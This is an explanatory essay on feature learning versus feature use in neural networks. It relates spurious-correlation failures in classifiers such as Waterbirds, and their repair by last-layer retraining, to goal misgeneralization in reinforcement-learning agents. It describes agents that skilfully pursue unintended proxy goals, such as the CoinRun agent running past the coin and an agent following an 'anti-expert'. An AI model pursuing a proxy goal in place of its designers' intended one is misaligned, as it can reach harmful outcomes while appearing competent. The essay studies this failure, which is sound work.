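# Feature use and feature learning as a model of goal and capability misgeneralization

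## Spurious features in classifiers and wrong goals in agents

A neural network can do well on its training data and then fail in new conditions for two reasons. It may never have learned to detect the property that matters, which is a failure of feature learning. Or it may detect the property well enough but give it too little weight when producing an answer, which is a failure of feature use. In experiments on image classifiers, the problem has surprisingly often been feature use. This makes the classifiers easier to fix, because changing a few weights takes far less compute than retraining the network.

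AI safety researchers draw a similar distinction for agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions to achieve some result. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may lose the ability to do its task, which is usually called capability misgeneralization. It may also keep the ability but use it for something its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralization. An agent that has lost its skills can still cause accidents, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. So it would be very useful to know whether a wrong goal is the same kind of fault as an underweighted feature.

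### Training on average error

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. To train one, a developer collects examples $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$ and chooses a loss $\ell$, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong and small when it is right. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss over the $n$ examples as low as possible:

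$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. "Risk" is the expected loss on a new example, and "empirical" means that the developer estimates it from a finite sample. Each example counts equally, so a rare kind of example has little influence on the average. A low average is a good sign only for inputs that come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training examples. When the inputs in use differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift, the training average may be a poor guide to the loss on the new inputs.

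Most of the network's layers turn the input into a representation $h$, the network's internal activations, which we can treat as a long list of numbers. The rest of the network, the readout, turns $h$ into an answer or action. In a classifier, the readout is the last linear layer, which computes a weighted sum for each label $k$, $s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. A property of the photograph can therefore fail to affect the answer in two ways. Either $h$ may not encode it, or the weights $w_k$ may let other properties outweigh it.

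Researchers tell these cases apart with a probe, a simple classifier (often a logistic regression) trained on the representation to predict the property. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable. This shows only that $h$ contains the information, because the network's own readout may barely use it.

The core feature is the property that the designer wants the output to depend on. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in training but does not determine it, so the correlation can fail later. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects examples from earlier work. In ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, most pictures labelled "butterfly" also contain flowers, and most pictures of a tench (a freshwater fish) include the fisherman holding it. Networks trained to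 recognise pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

### Waterbirds

The strength of such a correlation is hard to measure exactly in natural photographs, so Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set in which they could set it. The task is to classify the bird in a picture as a waterbird or a landbird. They started from a public collection of bird photographs with a pixel-accurate outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and every other species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from a separate collection of scenes.

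In the training set 95% of the waterbirds got a water background and 95% of the landbirds got a land background. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Together, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, a group being the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
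| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print these four sizes but attach them to the wrong groups. The assignment in the table follows from Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.) Group labels mark which group each picture belongs to, and ERM does not use them.

The counts in the table show why the background becomes a shortcut. A classifier that ignored the bird and predicted "waterbird" whenever it detected water would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the set, so a classifier could fail on all of them and still reach 98.8%. Training to reduce average error therefore puts only weak pressure on the classifier to do better, and a large network can fit the exceptions one at a time without learning anything that would help it classify the next waterbird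 in a forest.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on other photographs. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. This created the distribution shift and provided enough pictures from the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. The network correctly classified essentially all of its training pictures, including those in the rarest group. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%. This average weights each group by its share of the training set, which is why it is so high even though half the test backgrounds are misleading. The network's worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%.

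The dependence on the background is clearer with less training. After one pass through the data, a network averaged 93.8% accuracy and got 6.7% in its worst group, close to the 95% and 0% that a pure background rule would get.

The gap also appears outside pasted pictures. In one task, a classifier had to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men. The same kind of training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. A language model that had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with words like "never" as the spurious feature, reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

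None of these scores identifies the cause of a network's errors. A network that cannot distinguish a gull from a sparrow would make much the same mistakes as one that can but gives more weight to the trees behind the gull.

### Rewards, policies and CoinRun

For many tasks, nobody can write down the right answer to each input, because what matters is the outcome of a long series of actions. The usual method for such tasks is reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and after each step it receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to the desired result. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward across the situations the agent meets in training, so a rare situation again counts for little.

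Langosco and colleagues took their main example from CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps and saw only the game's pixels. The levels varied too much for it to rely on memorised moves, and it learned to run, jump and dodge in levels it had never seen.

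In the test levels, the coin was at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

"Go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour in every training level, so the reward did not favour the intended goal over the other. A goal like "go right", which matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere, is a proxy. The reward itself was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this experiment in the second *International AI Safety Report* to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user gives the system is already an imperfect stand-in for what they want.

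Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was trying to go right or to reach the end wall, since it had always found the coin next to that wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right.

The critic, a second output of the same system, estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the policy. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The policy and critic use the same representation, produced by shared image-processing layers, but they had learned two different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

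### The 2% result

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They then tested each agent on levels with a randomly placed coin and counted how often it missed the coin and went to the end. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made this far less common, and a larger share reduced it further.

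A count like this needs a baseline, because an agent that ignored coins would still run into one sometimes. The researchers therefore worked out how often such an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even agents trained without any displaced coins missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implies. Their policies may therefore have responded to the coin to some extent, though a small difference in behaviour is weak evidence about what a network represents.

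The share of levels that must break the usual pattern varies from game to game, and 2% was the smallest share that Langosco and colleagues tried apart from zero. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares as low as one level in 100,000 in three simple maze games of their own. In one game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. Standard training kept producing mice that headed for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while a game in which the cheese usually lies on a dish needed only about 1%.

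The same arithmetic as with the 56 waterbirds explains part of this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels on which the goal and the proxy require different behaviour, and scale the total reward so that it runs from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then falls short of the best possible average by at most $\alpha$. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can end with the proxy policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that this can happen. Which policy training arrives at also depends on what is easy for the network to learn, and that may be why the dish and the corner differ by a factor of ten.

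### Whether a wrong goal is a cheap repair

Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can resemble the problem classifiers have with unreliable features. The right-hand end of the level corresponds to the water behind the bird, and a few levels with a displaced coin have roughly the same effect on the agent as more images of waterbirds in forests would have on the classifier. Such examples are disambiguating data because the intended target and the proxy differ on them, and the label or reward marks the intended answer.

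The resemblance matters in practice because Kirichenko and colleagues found that they could often fix the classifier by keeping its representation and retraining only the last layer. This suggests that the right feature was already in the network and only the readout was wrong. A wrong goal in an agent might be fixable in the same way. An agent that runs past the coin can already cross the level, and perhaps its representation also encodes the coin. If so, it might be possible to retarget the agent, that is, to change what it aims at while keeping what it knows and can do.

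Two things limit this hope. First, someone must supply information about which target was intended, because data in which the coin and the right-hand end always coincide cannot distinguish them. Second, the model may never have learned the intended concept, in which case its representation contains nothing for a new readout to use.

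## How a classifier can learn the right feature and not use it

Nobody knows in advance whether a real network's representation contains the core feature, so it is easier to start with a classifier small enough to solve by hand, where we choose what the representation contains.

A network computes a representation $\phi(x)$ from an input $x$. With only two labels, +1 and −1, the readout needs just one list of weights $w$. The classifier computes the score $w \cdot \phi(x)$ and outputs its sign. Ordinary training adjusts $\phi$ and $w$ together, but we can hold $\phi$ fixed and find the $w$ that gives the lowest average error.

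### Two features and two readouts

Let $\phi(x)$ consist of two numbers, $c$ and $s$, and let the two labels be equally common. The core feature is the label plus noise, $c = y + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.5. The spurious feature $s$ equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ the rest of the time, independently of the noise in $c$. In Waterbirds terms, the classifier has a blurry view of the bird and a perfectly clear view of the background.

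Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average of $(y - w_c c - w_s s)^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations, in which $E$ is the average over the training distribution:

$$E[c^2]\,w_c + E[cs]\,w_s = E[cy], \qquad E[cs]\,w_c + E[s^2]\,w_s = E[sy]$$

The averages follow from the set-up. $E[c^2]$ is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, and $E[s^2]$ and $E[cy]$ are both 1. $E[sy]$ is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, and so is $E[cs]$, because the noise in $c$ averages out. The equations become

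$$1.5\,w_c + 0.9\,w_s = 1, \qquad 0.9\,w_c + w_s = 0.9$$

and their solution is $w_c = 0.19/0.69 \approx 0.28$ and $w_s = 0.45/0.69 \approx 0.65$.

When the two features agree, this readout is almost never wrong. When they disagree, it is right only if the core feature contributes more than the spurious one, which requires $c$ to exceed $0.65/0.28 \approx 2.4$ in the direction of the true label. In that direction, $c$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the readout is right in about 3% of these cases.

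If we refit the weights for the same two features on balanced data, where $s$ agrees with $y$ half the time, $E[cs]$ and $E[sy]$ are both 0, so $w_c = 1/1.5 \approx 0.67$ and $w_s = 0$. The classifier is right whenever the noise doesn't flip the sign of $c$, which is about 92% of the time in every group.

| Readout fitted on | Weights (core, spurious) | Accuracy where features agree | Accuracy where they disagree | Accuracy on the training distribution | Squared error on the training distribution |
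|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 0.28, 0.65 | almost 100% | 3% | 95% | 0.14 |
| Balanced data | 0.67, 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% | 0.33 |

The core feature is equally informative in both rows, and only the weights differ. The bad readout scores better on the measures that ordinary training uses. More data of the same kind would not help, since it would only make the estimates of 0.28 and 0.65 more precise.

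Least squares makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because it also penalises scores that are right by too wide a margin. The logistic loss, which most classifiers use, does not. In this example, its best weights are 4 for the core feature and about 2.9 for the spurious one, which give 97.6% accuracy overall and about 65% where the features disagree. No rule based on these two features can do better on the training distribution, so even a perfectly trained readout would lose much accuracy in the rare groups.

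### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that networks trained on Waterbirds and similar data sets often learn the right feature but don't use it. They trained copies of a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. They then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same birds against plain grey.

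| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds alone | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's data for this training included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It misclassified most of the ordinary pictures in its worst group, but with the background removed it did nearly as well as the network trained only on birds.

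Kirichenko and colleagues also swapped the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the shortcut. The pattern was the same, so the result does not depend on backgrounds being especially easy to learn. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, the network got 36.1% accuracy in its worst group on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds alone.

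They also compared the scores behind these answers. The score for a complete picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the two-feature classifier, where the score is $w_c c + w_s s$. This explains why a grey background helps so much. It removes most of the misleading background term, so the weaker bird term determines the answer.

Removing a feature is an imperfect test, because a network can also treat its absence as evidence. In Kirichenko and colleagues' second set of experiments, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and something harder to recognise underneath. The lower half determined the label, and the upper half was the spurious feature. They point out that a network may treat a blank upper half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

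They therefore also trained a probe on the representation, using balanced data. In one version, the lower half of the image was a 7 or a 9. After training with a perfect correlation, the network had 0% accuracy on its worst group, yet the probe identified the lower digit with 99% accuracy.

A probe can also succeed by using features that the network learned for another purpose. To check for this, the researchers trained a network on the upper digits alone and fitted the same kind of probe to the lower ones. This probe reached 92.5%, so only the difference between that and the original 99% is evidence that the first network had learned something from the lower digits. When the lower half was a coat or a dress and the correlation was perfect, the original network did no better than this control. At correlations of 99% and 95%, the original networks did better than the control on every version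 of the task, including one with cars and trucks.

### Deep feature reweighting

If the representation contains the core feature, then refitting only the last layer on balanced data should repair the classifier, as it did in the worked example. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting, or DFR. Their main version works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training set with ERM, without group labels.
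2. Throw away the last layer. Run a separate set of examples with group labels through the rest of the network and save the representation of each one.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. Rescale each number in the representation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression from the representations to the labels, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero.
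5. Repeat the sampling and fitting ten times, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

The separate examples in step 2 came from each data set's validation set, which developers normally set aside for choosing settings. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. The researchers chose it by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refitted on all of the validation set.

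The penalty matters because there is so little data. On Waterbirds, the new layer was trained on about 500 examples, while a ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 numbers. Worst-group accuracy was 87.7% without the penalty and 92.9% with it.

The natural comparison is Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds. It trains the whole network to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst, so it needs a group label for every training example. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, on the celebrity photographs (CelebA), on the sentence pairs (MultiNLI), and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women. Worst-group accuracies were:

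| | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO on three of the four datasets and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. As the worked example predicts, DFR also lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

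The starting score on Waterbirds varies a lot between experiments. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from ordinary training, compared with 74.9% here. Kirichenko and colleagues got only 24.1% when they used a stronger penalty on large weights during the first stage. Retraining the last layer of that network raised its score to 88.0%. The training settings affected how much the network used the bird far more than how well it represented the bird.

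A harder test removed the rare groups from the first stage and used them only to fit the new last layer. On CivilComments, the first stage therefore trained the network only on toxic comments that mentioned one of the demographic groups and harmless comments that mentioned none. The network's worst-group accuracy was 8.4%, and fitting a new last layer raised it to 66.5%. On CelebA, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%.

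DFR did worse on CelebA, at 80.7%, when the same examples were used to train the network and to fit the readout. The network represents the photographs of the few blond men it trained on differently from new ones, so a readout fitted to those photographs transfers less well. The main version of DFR therefore fits the readout to examples the network has not seen.

Retraining more of the network did not help either. On Waterbirds, retraining the last block of layers along with the readout gave 90.7%, and training every layer from scratch on the balanced examples gave 35.6%. A few hundred pictures are enough to choose weights for existing features but far too few to learn the features.

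### Better features or better weights

Group DRO changes the entire network, so it could work by improving the representation, the readout, or both. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by giving every network a new last layer fitted in the same way. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% with ordinary training, while accuracy with Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%.

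The same happened on their other data sets, which included satellite images and chest X-rays. Once every network had a refitted readout, none of the specialised training methods beat ordinary training by more than 1–2%. The best Group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a new readout, except on the satellite images, where the test pictures came from later years than the training pictures. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO works mainly by weighting the features better.

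Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, found something similar for a different kind of distribution shift. They trained networks on several domains, which are data sources that differ systematically from one another, and had them classify examples from a new domain. They froze the trained representation and fitted a linear readout using labelled examples from the new domain. They call this "cheating" because the task normally forbids it, and they did it only to find out what the representation could support.

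The refitted readout beat the best existing methods by around 10–15%. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, including the new one, though it was about 5% behind on a few domains.

These experiments show that the core feature is often decodable and that a linear readout can use it to classify new examples. They do not show that the network has a concept of a waterbird in any richer sense. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a representation can be good enough for the task without its features being semantically meaningful. The original readout also had no hidden tendency to rely on the bird; that tendency came later, from the balanced examples.

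In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) looked at what the new readout changes inside the network. They built artificial data in which each input is a string of +1s and −1s and each feature is a function of some of its entries. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries, and the spurious feature, which agreed with it 90% of the time, was the product of four. A small network trained on this data developed two groups of neurons, one for each feature.

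Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons that computed the spurious feature, and Qiu and colleagues report the same for several image data sets. The spurious feature remained in the representation even after the network had fully learned the core feature. The repair therefore changes only the last layer, and later refitting that layer on biased data could undo it.

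### The contribution of ImageNet

The Waterbirds networks began with weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many photographs of birds, so some of their bird features came from that pretraining.

To find out how much, Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, against 92.9% for a network whose earlier layers had also been trained on Waterbirds. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, whose labels include many of the same bird species, the figures were 94% without training the earlier layers on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

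Training from scratch supports the same conclusion. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and training a new last layer raised this only to 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, which is not many for learning what birds look like. The 94% on birds alone is therefore better evidence of how well the network kept and adapted what it had learned from ImageNet than of what it can learn from a biased data set.

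CelebA provides better evidence of learning, because it has many more pictures and pretraining on ImageNet helps less. A network trained on CelebA from scratch went from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new last layer, while a network trained only on ImageNet reached 73.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits, where each class had a usual colour. When the usual colour appeared in 99.5% of the training examples, the network had 0% accuracy on its worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 80.4%. A network trained without the correlation got 94.5%, so the representation was somewhat worse but still contained most of the information needed for the task.

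Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the same check on their domains. Fitting a linear readout to features from pretraining alone did not ensure good accuracy, even with labelled examples from the new domain, so ordinary training on the task must have added something useful.

### Balance in the retraining data

Later work reported that retraining the last layer could help even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the training set. This is surprising if the worked example is a good guide, because refitting on more data with a 95% correlation would give 0.28 and 0.65 again.

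Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on the same four data sets in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that the network squeezes its training examples into one tight cluster per class, and that fresh examples lead to a better readout because the network has not squeezed them. They found no strong evidence of such clustering within the usual length of training.

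They then varied the balance of the groups separately in the two stages, from 5 rare examples for every 100 common ones up to equal numbers, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. They compared each retrained network with one trained normally on all the data from both stages. Retraining clearly helped only when the second set was better balanced than the first, and a less balanced second set made the results worse. Methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to improve the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong.

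This corrects the explanation of DFR more than its results. The improvement comes from the balanced examples, and retraining the last layer is a low-compute way to use them. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, a retrained last layer typically did about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same balance. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal numbers are not always ideal.

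Hill and colleagues also point out that some Waterbirds labels are wrong. Like most researchers, they used the labels uncorrected, which is one more reason not to read much into differences of a point or two, such as the one between Group DRO and DFR.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested DFR under harsher conditions, with little data and very strong correlations that persisted in the validation set, as they might in a hospital with few unusual cases. DFR and Group DRO generally did worse than methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. The most consistent of these methods alters images to flip the network's answer, then adds the altered images to the training data.

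DFR may do poorly even if the representation contains the core feature, when the validation set has only a handful of unusual cases. DFR cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, so the new readout has only a few times that many examples to learn from. Delzer and Bender also found that with so few rare examples, validation accuracy was an unreliable way to choose settings.

### Shape and texture

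The gains were much smaller for a bias that affects ImageNet networks more generally. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, these networks tend to classify it by texture, while people usually go by shape. A network's shape bias is the share of such images that it classifies by shape, which is 21.4% for a standard ResNet-50.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried to raise shape bias by retraining a network's last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by image processing. Shape bias rose to 34.0%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained from scratch on the stylized images had a shape bias of 81.4%.

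The new last layer had 1.2 million images to learn from, so too little data is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the standard network does not represent shape well enough, or does not represent it in a form that a linear readout can use. Some of the bias came from the last layer's weights, but correcting the rest seems to require different features.

Izmailov and colleagues' results on satellite images show a similar limit. The task is to assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use, and the groups are regions of the world. The best network with a refitted last layer classified only 50.6% of images correctly in its worst region, though this was higher than any earlier published result.

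In theory, too, a network may or may not learn the core feature when a spurious one is present. In the artificial data that Qiu and colleagues used, a simpler or more reliable spurious feature slowed down the learning of the core feature. With an endless supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature even when the two features agreed 99% of the time, but with limited data the delay led to worse results. By contrast, *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that in a two-layer convolutional network, where each feature is a fixed direction in the input, gradient descent quickly aligns the neurons with the spurious direction and leaves their alignment with the core direction almost unchanged.

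## Where the comparison with goals and capabilities holds and where it breaks

When a classifier relies on the background, we can describe the fault exactly: some weights in its last layer are too large and others too small. Defining what it means for an agent to have the wrong goal is harder. In 2022, two research groups published definitions, which disagree about agents that never learned the intended feature.

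### Agents and devices

For Langosco and colleagues, an agent shows goal misgeneralization if it receives low reward in a new environment while still acting as if to maximise some other reward. The difficulty lies in "as if", because any behaviour, however aimless, maximises some reward (for instance, one paid for doing exactly that). They therefore compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces:

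$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first sum is the agent mixture, which is the probability of the trajectory if we know only that it came from an agent trying to maximize some reward. $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of each possible reward function $R$, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent trying to maximize $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$. The device mixture is the corresponding sum over devices $d$, which are unoptimized rules for turning observations into actions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its trajectories, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

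Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures for a 20-by-20 grid with a goal on one square. The possible rewards were one for each square the agent could reach, and a device was a table that chose a move from the type of square in front of it. They constructed the trajectories by rule, without training any agents:

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
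|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets one memorised path to the goal | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number means a better explanation. The agent mixture spreads its probability over hundreds of possible goals, but under the right goal it predicts almost every step of a direct route. It predicts random wandering poorly under every goal. The second row therefore shows goal misgeneralization, and the third shows a capability failure.

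The computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals. For CoinRun and their other games, they proposed a plausible proxy and showed that the behaviour fitted it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as low reward.

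Both mixtures depend only on behaviour. One agent may run past the coin because it gives the coin too little weight, and another because its network does not encode coins at all. If they produce the same trajectories, both are cases of goal misgeneralization.

### Quick tuning

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. The model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if we can view the model as doing that task well without any tuning. This does not require the model to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

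Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits a different goal. If the model is not capable of the task, Shah and colleagues call the problem a capability failure. They present the capability requirement as an extra condition that the definition of Langosco and colleagues lacks.

Their simplest example has no neural network. An assistant books flights for Alice by giving each flight a score $\theta \cdot \phi$. The features $\phi$ are the flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and $\theta$ is a list of three weights. Alice strongly prefers non-stop flights, dislikes night flights and likes low prices, which corresponds to $\theta = (-1, -5, -3)$. The assistant looks for weights that reproduce two of her past choices:

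| Flight Alice chose | Flights she turned down |
|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 | One stop, night, cost 4; one stop, day, cost 8 |
| Non-stop, night, cost 8 | One stop, night, cost 5; one stop, day, cost 7 |

Alice took the only non-stop flight both times, so her choices fit many sets of weights, including $(1, -5, 2)$. With these weights, the assistant prefers expensive flights at night. Suppose it must choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at cost 4 and one by night at cost 8. It scores them 4 and 10 and books the night flight, while Alice's own weights would give −4 and −11.

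This is a pure case of feature use, and correcting it takes very little data. If Alice once picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, that choice rules out every positive weight on cost. If she picks a day flight over a night flight at the same price, that rules out every positive weight on night flights.

For this example, Shah and colleagues take quick tuning to mean changing $\theta$ directly. The assistant is therefore capable of picking the most expensive flight, using weights $(1, 0, 0)$. It is not capable of picking the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because none of its features counts them. If Alice wanted the fewest daytime legs, the same bad bookings would be a capability failure.

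Under this definition, a learned but unused feature leads to goal misgeneralization and an unlearned one to capability misgeneralization. The claim that goal misgeneralization can be repaired with little retraining is then close to true by definition, since a system that needed extensive retraining would not count as a case of it. How often systems that competently do the wrong thing meet this definition is still an empirical question. Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, the claim about repair is itself empirical and may be false.

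The two kinds of failure are hard to separate in practice. The earlier layers may need only a little extra training to supply a feature missing from the last layer's input, and nobody has said how much tuning counts as quick. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. For their own examples, they require the system to visibly retain capabilities, which is easier to check than whether someone could quickly tune it to do the intended task.

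### The anti-expert

The best-known of these examples uses an agent built for another purpose. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) aimed to train agents that could pick up new behaviour by watching others. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gets a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for reaching a wrong one, and its observations include its past reward.

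In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present and might disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner had gone. It received no reward for following, but a separate loss for predicting the partner's relative position directly encouraged the network to represent where the partner was.

Shah and colleagues paired an agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collecting penalties, and did far worse than a random policy. They would have wanted the agent to follow at first, notice the penalty and then explore for itself. When they instead flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. They classify the first failure as goal misgeneralization and the second as capability misgeneralization.

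It is less clear whether the agent that followed the anti-expert had learned the intended feature. The network receives information about the penalties, and Shah and colleagues think the agent could in principle easily work out that it was visiting the wrong places. But every partner in training was reliable, so training offered little reward for recognising an unreliable one. Settling the question would require probing the representation or measuring how much tuning the agent needs.

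We can now separate two questions that the word "misgeneralization" runs together: whether the intended feature is decodable, and whether the behaviour is competent. The last two columns give the kind of misgeneralization under each definition:

| Intended feature | Behaviour | Example | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Competent | Alice's assistant with the wrong weights | Goal | Goal |
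| Not decodable | Competent | The same assistant, if Alice wanted the fewest daytime legs | Goal | Capability |
| Decodable | Not competent | The agent with the flipped view, if its network still encodes the right order | Capability | Capability |
| Not decodable | Not competent | A policy that has memorised one path and starts somewhere else | Capability | Capability |

The agent that follows the anti-expert belongs in the first or second row, depending on what a probe would find. How often we can hope to retarget agents easily depends on how many real failures belong in the first row.

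The third row shows why the difficulty of a repair is an unreliable way to diagnose the fault, since an easy repair does not show that the goal was wrong. Turning the picture the right way up would fix the agent with the flipped view at once, without retraining. Its skills were intact all along, and by the quick-tuning test it arguably never lost the capability.

### Matching the parts

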